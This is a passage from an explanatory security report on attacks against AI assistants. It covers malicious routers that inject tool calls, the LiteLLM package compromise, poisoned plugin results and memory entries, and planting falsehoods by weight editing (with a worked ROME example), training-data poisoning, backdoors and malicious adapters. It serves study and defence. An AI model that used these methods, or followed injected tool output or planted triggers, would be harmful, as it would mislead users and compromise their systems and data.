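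The users may have chosen a router whose operator meant no harm, and they could not see that a stranger's server had joined the route. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in August 2026 with a similar result. A researcher put a decoy model service online, and others soon relabelled it with the names of popular models and listed it as free. The decoy then received a real coding session, including the conversation, a list of files and the tools the assistant could use.

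### What the user's side can block

Fu and colleagues tested whether coding assistants would carry out tool calls that a router had inserted. They recorded sessions on three programming tasks and replayed them through their own router, which inserted one malicious call at a random point. They used 400 different malicious calls, for a total of 1,200 runs in each setting. They also varied how well the router disguised the insertion, from replacing the model's answer outright to regenerating it around the malicious call.

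Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode were set to run calls without asking, and they blocked none of the calls the router inserted, whichever method it used. Stricter settings didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through an instruction to the model, which has no effect on a router. Where an assistant had a second model review its actions, the review requests went through the same router. Fu and colleagues left out settings in which a person approves each call, so they did not measure how often a careful user would stop the attack.

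A user might not notice the insertions afterwards, since they lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In Luo and colleagues' tests on real bug fixes for the web framework Django, the router introduced a security weakness in 69% of cases while the project's public tests still passed.

Liu, Shou and colleagues tested three defences that need no help from the provider. One, a policy gate, blocks commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. Another, anomaly screening, scores each tool call for suspicious features. The table shows the results as Crosley reports them.

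| Defence | Altered commands caught | Substituted packages caught | Selective attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Anomaly screening, stricter threshold | 43.5% | Almost none | Not reported | 1.0% |

The third defence logs every request and response, using about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The log can show later which sessions and passwords went through a bad router, but it doesn't block anything.

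The gate's perfect score comes from artificial examples of the attacks it was designed for. In another test, attackers who knew how it worked got past it every time, for example by placing their code on a permitted site. When Fu and colleagues tried a similar gate on their 400 calls, it stopped only 31% to 44%. Many of those calls did something the gate doesn't check, such as writing insecure code into a file. The gate also wouldn't help the travel assistant, because changing a flight date involves no download.

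A separate model that reviewed each call did somewhat better, stopping 39% to 64%, provided the host contacted it directly and not through the router. However, between 9% and 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless, depending on the reviewing model and the type of insertion.

None of these defences stops a router from copying what it reads. Broader limits on what tool calls may do can reduce the damage from an altered call, but they can't keep the request private.

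### The LiteLLM compromise

Running one's own router removes the unknown operator, but the software can still be compromised. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines, and sent them to a web domain that imitated LiteLLM's own.

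LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their automated release process. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP had published a malicious version of Trivy five days earlier. The attacker seems to have used stolen credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI, so the malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code.

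Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the discovery to luck. A bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it was on.

People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole router, were unaffected because it installs preset versions of its components. People who requested the latest version during the attack could get a malicious one, as could anyone whose other software installed LiteLLM automatically. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on the machine. It also replaced its own credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and published a clean version through a rebuilt release process. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* says its staff and an outside firm found no sign of compromise in the last 20 versions.

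In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the part of LiteLLM that handles requests, so it could probably also have read or altered conversations. LiteLLM's account describes only credential theft.

A router is an attractive target because it holds the keys to every provider its owner uses. Crosley describes a later flaw, made public in August 2026, that let anyone with an account on a company's LiteLLM router make it send those keys to an address they chose.

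### Signed responses

Connecting directly to the provider avoids all these problems but gives up the benefits of a router. For people who still use one, Liu, Shou and colleagues propose that the provider sign its responses. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. The provider would sign each tool call, and the host would check the signature before running the call. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, which lets the receiving server detect changes to a message.

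A signature over the entire response would fail too often, because honest routers reformat messages. Luo and colleagues built a version called sign-c that signs only the parts of the response that determine what the host does, such as the tool's name and arguments, in a form that survives harmless reformatting. A small program on the user's machine checks the signature. It also keeps a record of which routes should carry a signature, so a router can't avoid the check by deleting the signature. In their tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, which is less than 2 milliseconds on a ten-second answer.

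A valid signature proves that the tool call came from the provider, but the call could still be a bad one, since a model with tampered weights would get valid signatures too. The signature also doesn't cover the text the user reads, so a router could leave the flight search alone and still change the final answer to recommend the wrong flight.

Requests also need protection, because if a router changes the question, the provider will sign an answer to the altered version. Sign-c therefore signs requests on the user's machine, and *AEX* (2026), a related proposal, ties each signed response to the request the client sent. The router can still read everything unless the provider also supports sign-c's optional encryption of the message body.

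The main obstacle is that providers have to take part. In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls.

### Routers in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS to work without the provider's help. The part of the router that handles unencrypted text runs in an enclave, a section of a computer that the processor isolates even from the machine's owner. Before sending a request, a program on the user's machine obtains a hash of the enclave's code, signed by the hardware, in a process called attestation. The program sends the request only if the hash matches a version of the code that the user has approved, and it uses an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

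The operator can still choose accounts and bill users but can't read or change messages, or redirect them to a server outside a fixed list. AEGIS blocked tampering and key theft in the researchers' tests. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, of which 3.7 came from ordinary routing. A 4-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds longer.

Because AEGIS passes messages along unchanged, it also can't translate between providers' formats, a convenience that is one reason people use routers.

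Attestation proves which code is running but doesn't prove that the code is harmless, so somebody has to read it. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles messages to 851 lines to make that review practical. When they planted ten faults in the code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, but a malicious author would presumably hide a fault more carefully.

The user must also trust the hardware maker, the organisations that certify the provider's web address, and the provider itself. The operator still sees the size and timing of each encrypted message, and researchers have previously reconstructed parts of assistants' answers from that information alone.

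Some commercial routers already use attested hardware and issue signed receipts. Phala's *Attested Routing*, the documentation for one of them, warns that a receipt marked "verified" proves nothing until the user checks its signature, the router's attestation, and the hashes of the request and response. The receipt arrives only after the router has received the request, so checking it can reveal a problem but can't keep Priya's email private.

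## How a malicious plugin feeds users false information

Signed responses and attested routers protect messages between the assistant and the model, but neither would show that an answer relies on a false fare from the flight plugin.

Suppose a flight-search plugin's author earns a commission on a 9:40 flight to Lisbon. The plugin omits a cheaper airline from its results but lists the other flights accurately. The results pass the host application's format check because every field is formatted correctly. The model has no other source for today's fares, so it tells the user that the 9:40 is the cheapest option. The claim reads like any other answer from the assistant, and nothing shows the user that it came from the plugin's author.

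The host has little to check a malicious tool's result against. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by default, the host receives no record of what the tool did to produce the result. The host can check whether the result fits the tool's description, but the attacker wrote both.

### How this differs from a model's own errors

Language models also make things up without any attacker, which people usually call hallucination. A hallucinating model adds a falsehood that was not in its input, whereas a malicious plugin puts the falsehood into the input and the model repeats it accurately.

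Having an assistant look up the answer, the usual remedy for hallucination, doesn't help if the source is malicious. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares the same assistants with accurate tool results, misleading ones and none at all. It reports that assistants that benefited from accurate results could do worse with misleading results than with none.

Asking the same question again may expose a hallucination, because a model often invents different details each time, but a malicious plugin can return the same false information, such as a wrong fare, every time. The plugin's developer can also choose when it starts giving false information. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investment tool that normally provides accurate analysis but at some point urges the user to buy a particular stock. A user who had checked the tool's earlier advice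 would have good reason to trust it.

A plugin can cause a false answer even when its author doesn't choose what the answer says. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that claims to provide live stock prices but has no connection to any price data. When the user asks for Apple's share price, the misleading description leads the model to make one up.

### False values returned directly

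Zhao and colleagues built a malicious MCP server for each of 12 types of attack. Three types use the server's name and description, its launch settings or its start-up code. The other nine use the description, code or output of one of the three things a server can offer an assistant: tools, resources (data for the assistant to read) and prompt templates (ready-made requests that the user can pick).

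The researchers ran the servers in the chat application Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and a host they built with the open-source framework fast-agent. They paired these hosts with GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten combinations. They tried each attack 15 times per combination, always in a new conversation, and counted an attempt as successful if the server achieved its intended effect.

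Attacks through the server's name and description succeeded 94% of the time, and those through launch settings and start-up code always succeeded. The table gives the averages for the other nine types. The figures for resources and prompt templates come from fewer combinations because the tests in Cursor covered only the first six types.

| What the server offers | Attack in the description | Attack in the code | Attack in the output |
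|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Resources | 66.7% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Prompt templates | Not measured | 100% | 46.7% (the six rates behind this figure average 61.1%) |

Attacks using malicious tool output succeeded in all 150 trials. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the hosts put tool results into the context without filtering them and that all the models passed the malicious content on to users.

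This is not quite a success rate for false information, because the researchers' category of malicious tool output also includes phishing links, instructions to use other tools, attempts to forward private data, and results long enough to overload the host. The paper doesn't specify which of these the test server used. The 150 trials also repeated one attack, so they don't measure how often a different falsehood would work.

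#### What models did with plausible falsehoods

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models ordinary tasks and a tool to help with each one, then falsified only the part of the tool's result that mattered for the answer. They also tested each model without the tool, to see how often a false result replaced an answer the model already knew.

| Tool | Example of a plausible falsehood | Repeated by the model | Repeated when the model could answer correctly without the tool |
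|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A former German chancellor named as the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second model that summarises documents | A research paper's central method replaced with another | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| A program that does arithmetic | A number up to twice as large as the true one | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. When given altered search results, several answered Albert II.

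Cruder falsehoods worked less often. Models repeated invented names or implausible numbers from search results 36.9% of the time, and values unrelated to the question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, 12.6% of the time.

Individual models differed widely in how often they repeated false results, especially in arithmetic. Muse Glimmer repeated 4.9% of the plausible false results and GPT-5.4 nano repeated 60.4%, although both solved about 93% of the problems without help. Models were much more likely to accept a wrong number from the arithmetic tool than the same number from the user.

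In web search, models repeated falsehoods more often when the true answer changes quickly. The travel assistant is vulnerable to this because fares can change within hours and no model could have learned today's fare in training.

#### Resisting instructions but accepting false facts

In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed poisoned tool descriptions less than 2% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested the same two models, along with GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6, on a subset of their search questions. All four repeated about half of the plausible falsehoods. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they repeated the falsehood 33% to 40% of the time.

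The two studies are too different to compare their percentages directly, but the gap probably exists because a poisoned description has to tell the model to do something, such as read a private file, which safety training can teach it to refuse, while a false fare contains no instruction. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) describes "forced output", an attack in which a tool's provider tries to control what the assistant tells the user. The tool-response attacks it tests do this by inserting commands, which the model has a chance to recognise, whereas a plugin that simply returns the wrong price gives it no command to detect.

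Training models to distrust tools would have a drawback, because a model that always relied on its own memory would often be wrong. Without web search, the 14 models answered only 54.7% of the search questions correctly. The tests may also overstate the danger for an assistant with several sources. Each search question had one fixed false answer, so a second search could return the same falsehood, whereas a second, uncompromised flight plugin might contradict the first.

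Models sometimes showed signs of detecting false results. Yang and colleagues found that the models often made more tool calls when the results were false. In some cases, a model's written reasoning included doubts about the result and even the correct answer, but its final answer still repeated the falsehood. Models rarely warned the user about the conflict. Telling the models to verify results reduced the problem with all three tools.

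### False values that corrupt a later step

A false value from a plugin can also make the assistant's answer wrong even when every later step is correct. If a currency plugin reports the wrong exchange rate, the assistant can do the arithmetic correctly for each hotel's price and still tell the user that a room is within budget when it isn't.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. It studies assistants in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting them one at a time. The host runs the program in a sandbox, and only the final result enters the model's context.

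In the example, a database records which passkeys open which doors in a building. The user asks which doors Emma can open, and the assistant gets the wrong answer as follows:

1. The program asks a tool on the malicious server for Emma's passkey.
2. The server returns P789012, which is John's passkey.
3. The program asks the database for all doors that P789012 opens.
4. The database correctly returns John's doors, and the assistant presents them as Emma's.

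The database is accurate, the query is valid, and a programmer reviewing the code would find nothing wrong. But a building manager who relied on the answer might leave Emma with access to a room she should not enter.

Felendler and colleagues tested the attack with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They say the results were consistent across the two models but give no success rate.

They list this attack as a risk only for assistants that write programs. An ordinary assistant would probably make the same mistake, because P789012 looks like any other passkey and the model would copy it into its next tool call. When the steps run as a program, though, the false passkey can go straight from one tool to the next without entering the context, so the model has no chance to catch the error.

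The researchers report that their defences stopped all the attacks they demonstrated. One defence is a second model that checks whether the result fits the user's request, but it is hard to see how that model could recognise a wrong passkey without knowing the right one.

In another attack, the malicious server described its database in a file that included an instruction to reverse the condition in the user's request. When the user asked who had access to door C, the assistant searched for people with access to other doors and reported that it had completed the task. The attack worked on both kinds of assistant. Unlike the false passkey, it left a suspicious instruction that someone could find.

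Yang and colleagues tested six models on tasks that required finding a fact with one tool and using it in a calculation with another. Average accuracy was above 98% when both tools gave correct results, and between 20% and 26% when both gave plausible false ones. The comparison doesn't show how much damage a single malicious tool, like the one in the passkey example, would do.

### Steering the assistant to a tool or product

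If the user has installed two flight plugins, the malicious one can return false fares only if the model chooses it. The model chooses largely based on each plugin's description, which the plugin's author writes.

Guo and colleagues tested two ways to exploit this, as part of a toolkit that covers 31 types of attack. In tool preference manipulation, the attacker writes a description that presents the malicious tool as the best or recommended option. In the other attack, the attacker writes in the description that the genuine tool is out of date and that the assistant should use the malicious one instead. They tried each attack ten times against each of four genuine tools, and counted an attempt as successful if the assistant used the malicious tool or produced the result the attacker wanted.

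| Genuine tool | Malicious tool described as the best | Genuine tool described as out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 70% | 100% |
| Fetch | 90% | 80% |
| Search_servers | 80% | 90% |
| Use_tool | 50% | 80% |

These percentages are very rough because each comes from only ten trials. Seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Guo and colleagues say that falsely claiming a tool is out of date is the stronger attack. Across all four tools, it succeeded 35 times out of 40, compared with 29 for the other attack, but a gap of that size could be chance. The results do show that a few words of unsupported praise can often decide which tool an assistant uses.

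Zhao and colleagues tested how models respond to misleading descriptions of resources and found large differences between them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the malicious resource every time, while o3 did so in only 13.3% of trials and usually chose no resource, citing doubts about authenticity. The researchers also point out that a developer may exaggerate a tool's usefulness for purely commercial reasons. A flight plugin with no malicious purpose would affect the model's choice in the same way if its description called it the best.

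#### The 2023 shopping chatbot

An attacker may care more about what the user buys than about which tool the assistant uses. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, using an online shop's chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Users asked it to compare two similar products, such as a banana and a pear, and the attacker wanted it to favour one of them.

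The attacker controlled the application itself, which corresponds to the host in an integrated assistant. The researchers tried three methods and checked the answers by hand:

| What the attacker did | Biased answers, GPT-3.5 | Biased answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0% |
| Added a preference to the user's question | 62% | 99% |
| Added a preference to the standing instructions | 97% | 100% |
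| Had the model rewrite its finished answer | 83% | 80% |

Given altered instructions to include fake customer reviews, GPT-3.5 did so in 98% of its answers and GPT-4 in every answer. One fake review praised bananas as a quick snack that kept the customer full for a long time.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who could change only the shop's product database. This attacker is more like a malicious plugin, which supplies information but does not control the host. The poisoned database made the chatbot insult customers in 78% to 100% of attempts. The researchers did not measure whether it could also make the chatbot favour a product. The inserted text contained explicit commands, so the experiment did not test whether the models would treat false product information as true.

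Later studies fill part of this gap. Zhao and colleagues tested malicious plugins in real host applications, and Yang and colleagues tested much newer models with false facts that contained no commands. Neither study measured how often a false result changes what a person buys.

### False entries in the assistant's memory

Uninstalling a plugin removes its tools and descriptions, but anything the assistant has saved to memory can remain. The travel assistant's memory already contains notes about aisle seats and the user's passport. Suppose the flight plugin returns a list of fares with an added instruction to remember that the user prefers a particular airline. If the model sends a request to save this preference and the host allows it, the preference becomes another note. The host then adds the note to later conversations, where it looks like something the user once said.

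The false entry could affect answers unrelated to the original plugin. Months later, the user might install a legitimate flight plugin that lists fares accurately, and the assistant could still recommend the attacker's airline because of the saved preference. Unless the host records where each entry came from, the user would have little reason to connect the recommendation with a plugin they had removed.

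Companies have already tried to plant such entries, though through links rather than plugins. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies in 14 industries.

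These figures count attempts, not how many assistants saved the entry or how many users received biased advice. They do show that ordinary businesses, not only criminals, see a benefit in changing what an assistant remembers. A plugin developer would have the same incentive and more opportunities, because a button works only when a user clicks it, while a plugin can attempt the change each time the assistant uses it.

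### Whether users notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete realistic tasks with assistants that the researchers had compromised. The nine scenarios included travel planning, healthcare and software development. In one, the participant had to choose the best job candidate with help from an assistant, and a hidden note in a résumé biased the assistant's advice.

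Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% had said they felt confident spotting the risks of AI. Technical experts often did worse than others, apparently because they focused on how the assistant worked rather than on what it told them. Security warnings often increased trust because participants took them as a sign of transparency.

The study does not separate the effect of false plugin results from that of other attacks. Five scenarios targeted what the assistant read, three targeted its memory, and only one targeted its tools. Some attacks were also hidden, such as one in which an email assistant stole information and deleted the evidence, so participants had less to notice than they would with a false statement. People may also check more carefully when spending their own money than when completing a researcher's task.

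How easily a user can catch a falsehood also depends on the subject. A user can compare the recommended fare with the airline's website in a minute, if they think of doing so. The building manager would need another way to find out which passkey belongs to Emma. A traveler with a confirmation for a flight that doesn't exist will eventually find out, but perhaps only at the airport.

### Far fewer documented cases than thefts

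Security companies have documented many thefts through malicious plugins and browser extensions, but by early December 2026 there seemed to be no confirmed public case of a malicious plugin misleading real users with false tool results. Two similar cases used other methods. The prompts that Microsoft found arrived through links, and the tampered models on Hugging Face gave answers instructing users to run a harmful command because attackers had altered the models' chat templates.

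Theft is probably an easier way to make money than feeding users false information. A stolen wallet key is valuable immediately, but an attacker earns nothing from a false fare unless the user acts on it.

False results are also harder to detect than data theft. Theft often leaves a trace in network traffic, but a false fare arrives over the same connection as a true one, and detecting it requires knowing the real fare at that moment. Even then, the plugin's author could say the fare was out of date.

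## How a compromised model spreads false information

A compromised model writes every answer the assistant gives, so an attacker who controls it can make it misreport accurate fares from a flight plugin or answer falsely when the assistant uses no plugin. A malicious flight plugin can falsify only the results it returns.

An attacker's best targets are probably facts the model recalls from memory. A false airfare planted in the weights would soon be out of date, and the assistant would normally look up the real one. But if the user asks whether a certain airline refunds cancelled tickets, the assistant may answer without checking. Everyone who uses that copy of the model could get the same false answer for as long as they use it.

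An attacker can plant a falsehood in a model by editing its weights, poisoning its training data, or publishing a malicious adapter for it.

### Editing one fact

An attacker needs a model's weights to edit it, and then has to get people to use the altered copy. The edit takes little work because it needs no training dataset. The attacker picks one false statement and changes one table of weights so that the model produces it.

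This works because language models seem to store many facts in particular layers, where a table of weights W acts somewhat like a lookup table. What goes into W is a list of numbers called the key, k, which represents the subject of a sentence, such as insulin. What comes out is another list, the value, which represents what the model associates with that subject, such as treating high blood sugar. The attacker wants the same key to produce a different value, v, such as treating low blood sugar. In simplified form, the edited table is

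W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Wk is the value the model currently produces for the key, so v − Wk is the difference between the value the attacker wants and the current one. Multiplying by kᵀ, the key written as a row, turns that difference into a table of the same shape as W. Dividing by kᵀk, the sum of the squares of the key's numbers, gives the change the right size.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers each, and W has rows (1,0) and (0,1), so it returns every input unchanged. The attacker wants the key k = (1,0) to produce v = (0,1).

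1. Wk is (1,0), so v − Wk is (−1,1).
2. Multiplying by kᵀ gives a table with rows (−1,0) and (1,0). Since kᵀk is 1, the division changes nothing.
3. Adding this table to W gives W′, with rows (0,0) and (1,1).

W′ turns (1,0) into (0,1), as the attacker wanted. It still leaves (0,1) unchanged, because that input has no overlap with the key. Inputs that partly overlap with the key also change. For example, W left (1,1) unchanged, but W′ turns it into (0,2).

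An edit can therefore be narrow, but it rarely affects only one sentence. A reworded question about insulin produces a key close to the original, so the model gives the same false answer. Most unrelated subjects have keys that overlap very little with the original, so the edit barely affects them. The full formula, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 as Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), also reduces the edit's effect on keys that are common in ordinary text.

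#### 1,025 false medical facts

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues used this method on four open models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They tested it on 1,025 false biomedical statements written with help from GPT-4o. A doctor checked 50 of the entries and found 47 fully consistent with the intended falsehood.

After an edit, a model was much less likely to complete the sentence correctly and much more likely to complete it with the falsehood, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The falsehood also appeared in longer answers. For example, an edited version of GPT-J, a 2021 model, answered several questions by describing nitroprusside, a blood pressure drug, as a treatment for high blood sugar. The edits did not change the models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text.

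Han and colleagues changed 1.1% of the weights, which is probably the share held by a single table. In GPT-J, such a table has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67 million of the model's 6 billion weights. The formula can alter all of them, but the whole change comes from two lists containing 20,480 numbers in total.

The researchers seem to have made and tested most of these edits one at a time, so the study doesn't show that a single model could hold all 1,025 falsehoods and still work normally. A separate test suggests that a planted statement often fails to change the model's conclusions. The researchers edited Llama-3 8B with false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model changed its answer to 36% of the questions, and a changed answer isn't always wrong.

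They also report that the falsehoods persisted through a conversation, but this was to be expected, since a conversation doesn't change the weights.

#### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) showed how an edited model could reach users. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, a company developing a way to certify where models come from. They used ROME to edit GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing.

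According to the AI Incident Database, the company stated on the page that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention that the model would spread disinformation. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company revealed what it had done.

Huynh and Hardouin tested both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found only a 0.1% difference in accuracy. They concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landings, so the result shows only that the edit left an unrelated ability intact. The demonstration also doesn't show that anyone relied on the model.

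### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also put false text where an honest developer will collect it for training. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) compared this method with editing a model's weights. They tested both on BioGPT, a small medical model with the design of the much older GPT-2. Both methods put unsuitable terms into its answers about breast cancer care, so that it recommended, for example, the drug mesna instead of Tylenol for pain. Poisoning required access only to the training data, not to the model's weights, and the poisoned models wrote more coherent answers than the edited ones.

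An attacker who relies on the open web has less control. They can't be sure a developer will collect the text or keep it after filtering, and they may wait months for a model trained on it.

#### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers once assumed. That requirement would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random words. The backdoor worked if the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish.

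The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers found much the same with two other kinds of backdoor:

- **Switching language.** They continued the training of a model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German.
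- **Obeying harmful requests.** They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply, when a trigger was present, with requests they would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

None of these backdoors plants a false belief, which is probably harder to do. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, but it often contains accurate text that contradicts a false claim about, for example, a vaccine. A larger dataset usually contains more of this accurate text, so the number of documents needed to plant a false belief may grow with the dataset, while the number needed for a backdoor barely grows.

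Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

An earlier attack comes closer to planting an opinion. It used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an older Google model, treat chosen phrases as negative. An airline might use a similar attack to make an assistant describe a rival unfavorably. The trigger would be the rival's name, which ordinary users would type often.

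#### 2,000 articles about vaccines

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team, describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset. The team replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 AI-written articles containing vaccine misinformation. This led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

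Souly and colleagues produced a reliable backdoor with 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens. Oermann's team used more than twice as much poisoned text and got a modest shift. The studies used different models and measured different things, but the contrast fits the idea that a belief is harder to plant than a response to a trigger. However, misinformation of this kind can affect anyone who asks about vaccines, even if they don't use a special phrase.

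It is unclear whether the attacker would need the same number of articles in a larger dataset, 2,000, or the same percentage, which would be about 200,000 articles in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. Getting a developer to collect 200,000 articles would be harder than writing them, since Oermann's team generated 150,000 in 24 hours. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, says an attacker could hide the articles in the code of web pages, where visitors don't see them but a program that collects training data might.

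The standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The team then built a checker that compares a model's output with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation, though that figure doesn't measure how often it flagged sound advice.

### Adapters that advertise a link or a drug

To use a malicious adapter, an attacker has to train it on a suitable model and persuade users to add it to theirs.

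An edit made with the formula above is a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible kind. In the adapter form W + BA, B is the single column (v − Wk)/(kᵀk) and A is the single row kᵀ. An attacker could therefore distribute a single false fact as an adapter. Most adapters have a higher rank and can hold much more complex behaviour.

In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained malicious adapters for Meta's LLaMA, in versions with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights, and for ChatGLM2, a Chinese model with 6 billion. The simplest way to train one is to insert a trigger into some training questions and the attacker's text into their answers. The researchers developed two improved methods.

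In POLISHED, a stronger model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the planted text reads naturally, which cost less than $20 per dataset. In FUSION, an attacker who has no suitable training data trains an adapter on unrelated data to link the trigger very strongly to the planted text, then adds its weights to those of a good existing adapter. The existing adapter keeps answers to ordinary questions useful and mostly free of the planted text.

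#### Misinformation after a trigger

With LLaMA, the planted text was a phishing link that the model presented as a source of further information. On the 13-billion-parameter model, with 492 poisoned examples (5% of the data), FUSION raised the share of responses to triggered prompts that contained the link from about 50% to nearly 100%.

The researchers also combined their adapters with four other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, as a user might. FUSION still produced the link in 80% to 100% of triggered answers. The simple method's rate often dropped to almost zero, especially on the smallest model.

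With ChatGLM2, the planted text recommended an invented drug when the user asked for an effective one. The simple method made this text appear in more than 92.5% of triggered answers after training on only 100 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data. With the same share of poisoned data, the rate for POLISHED was less than 20%, possibly because the rewritten recommendations varied so much that the model did not learn to repeat the drug's name.

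The attack that Dong and colleagues call targeted misinformation is closer to a hidden advertisement than to a changed belief. The adapter makes the model insert a fixed phrase or link, and the experiments don't show that the model would reason from the false claim in other contexts, as Han and colleagues' edited models sometimes did. An advertisement would be enough for many attackers, such as one who wants a travel assistant to add the same booking link whenever someone asks about hotels.

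#### Malicious tool use

The same training can make an assistant take a false step while it appears to do what the user asked. Dong and colleagues connected LLaMA-33B to a command line through LangChain and chose a request to install a popular code editor as the trigger. The compromised model wrote a command that downloaded and ran the attacker's script instead. (The researchers used a harmless script.)

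The researchers tested 100 rewordings of the request because real users would phrase it in different ways. FUSION produced a working malicious command in up to 86% of cases, and the simple method did so in up to 64%. None of 100 unrelated commands triggered the attack. They trained these adapters on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090.

When researchers tried to make the assistant send phishing emails, the simple method produced the planted message in up to 63% of cases, but FUSION did not work. The researchers suspect that the email tool's longer instructions interfered with FUSION. An attacker therefore can't assume that a method that works with one tool will work with another.

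### Retraining a model to give harmful medical advice

An attacker who controls a model's fine-tuning can change its advice on a whole subject, without a trigger. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad advice written for real patients' notes. The advice discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations, or called for unnecessary scans. The table gives the share of about 200 patients for whom models trained on clean or poisoned examples made each recommendation.

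| Model | Vaccine, clean → poisoned | Dangerous drug combination, clean → poisoned | MRI scan, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that newer models are no better defended than older ones. Training changed the newer models a great deal, although GPT-4o resisted more than GPT-4 on vaccines and drug combinations.

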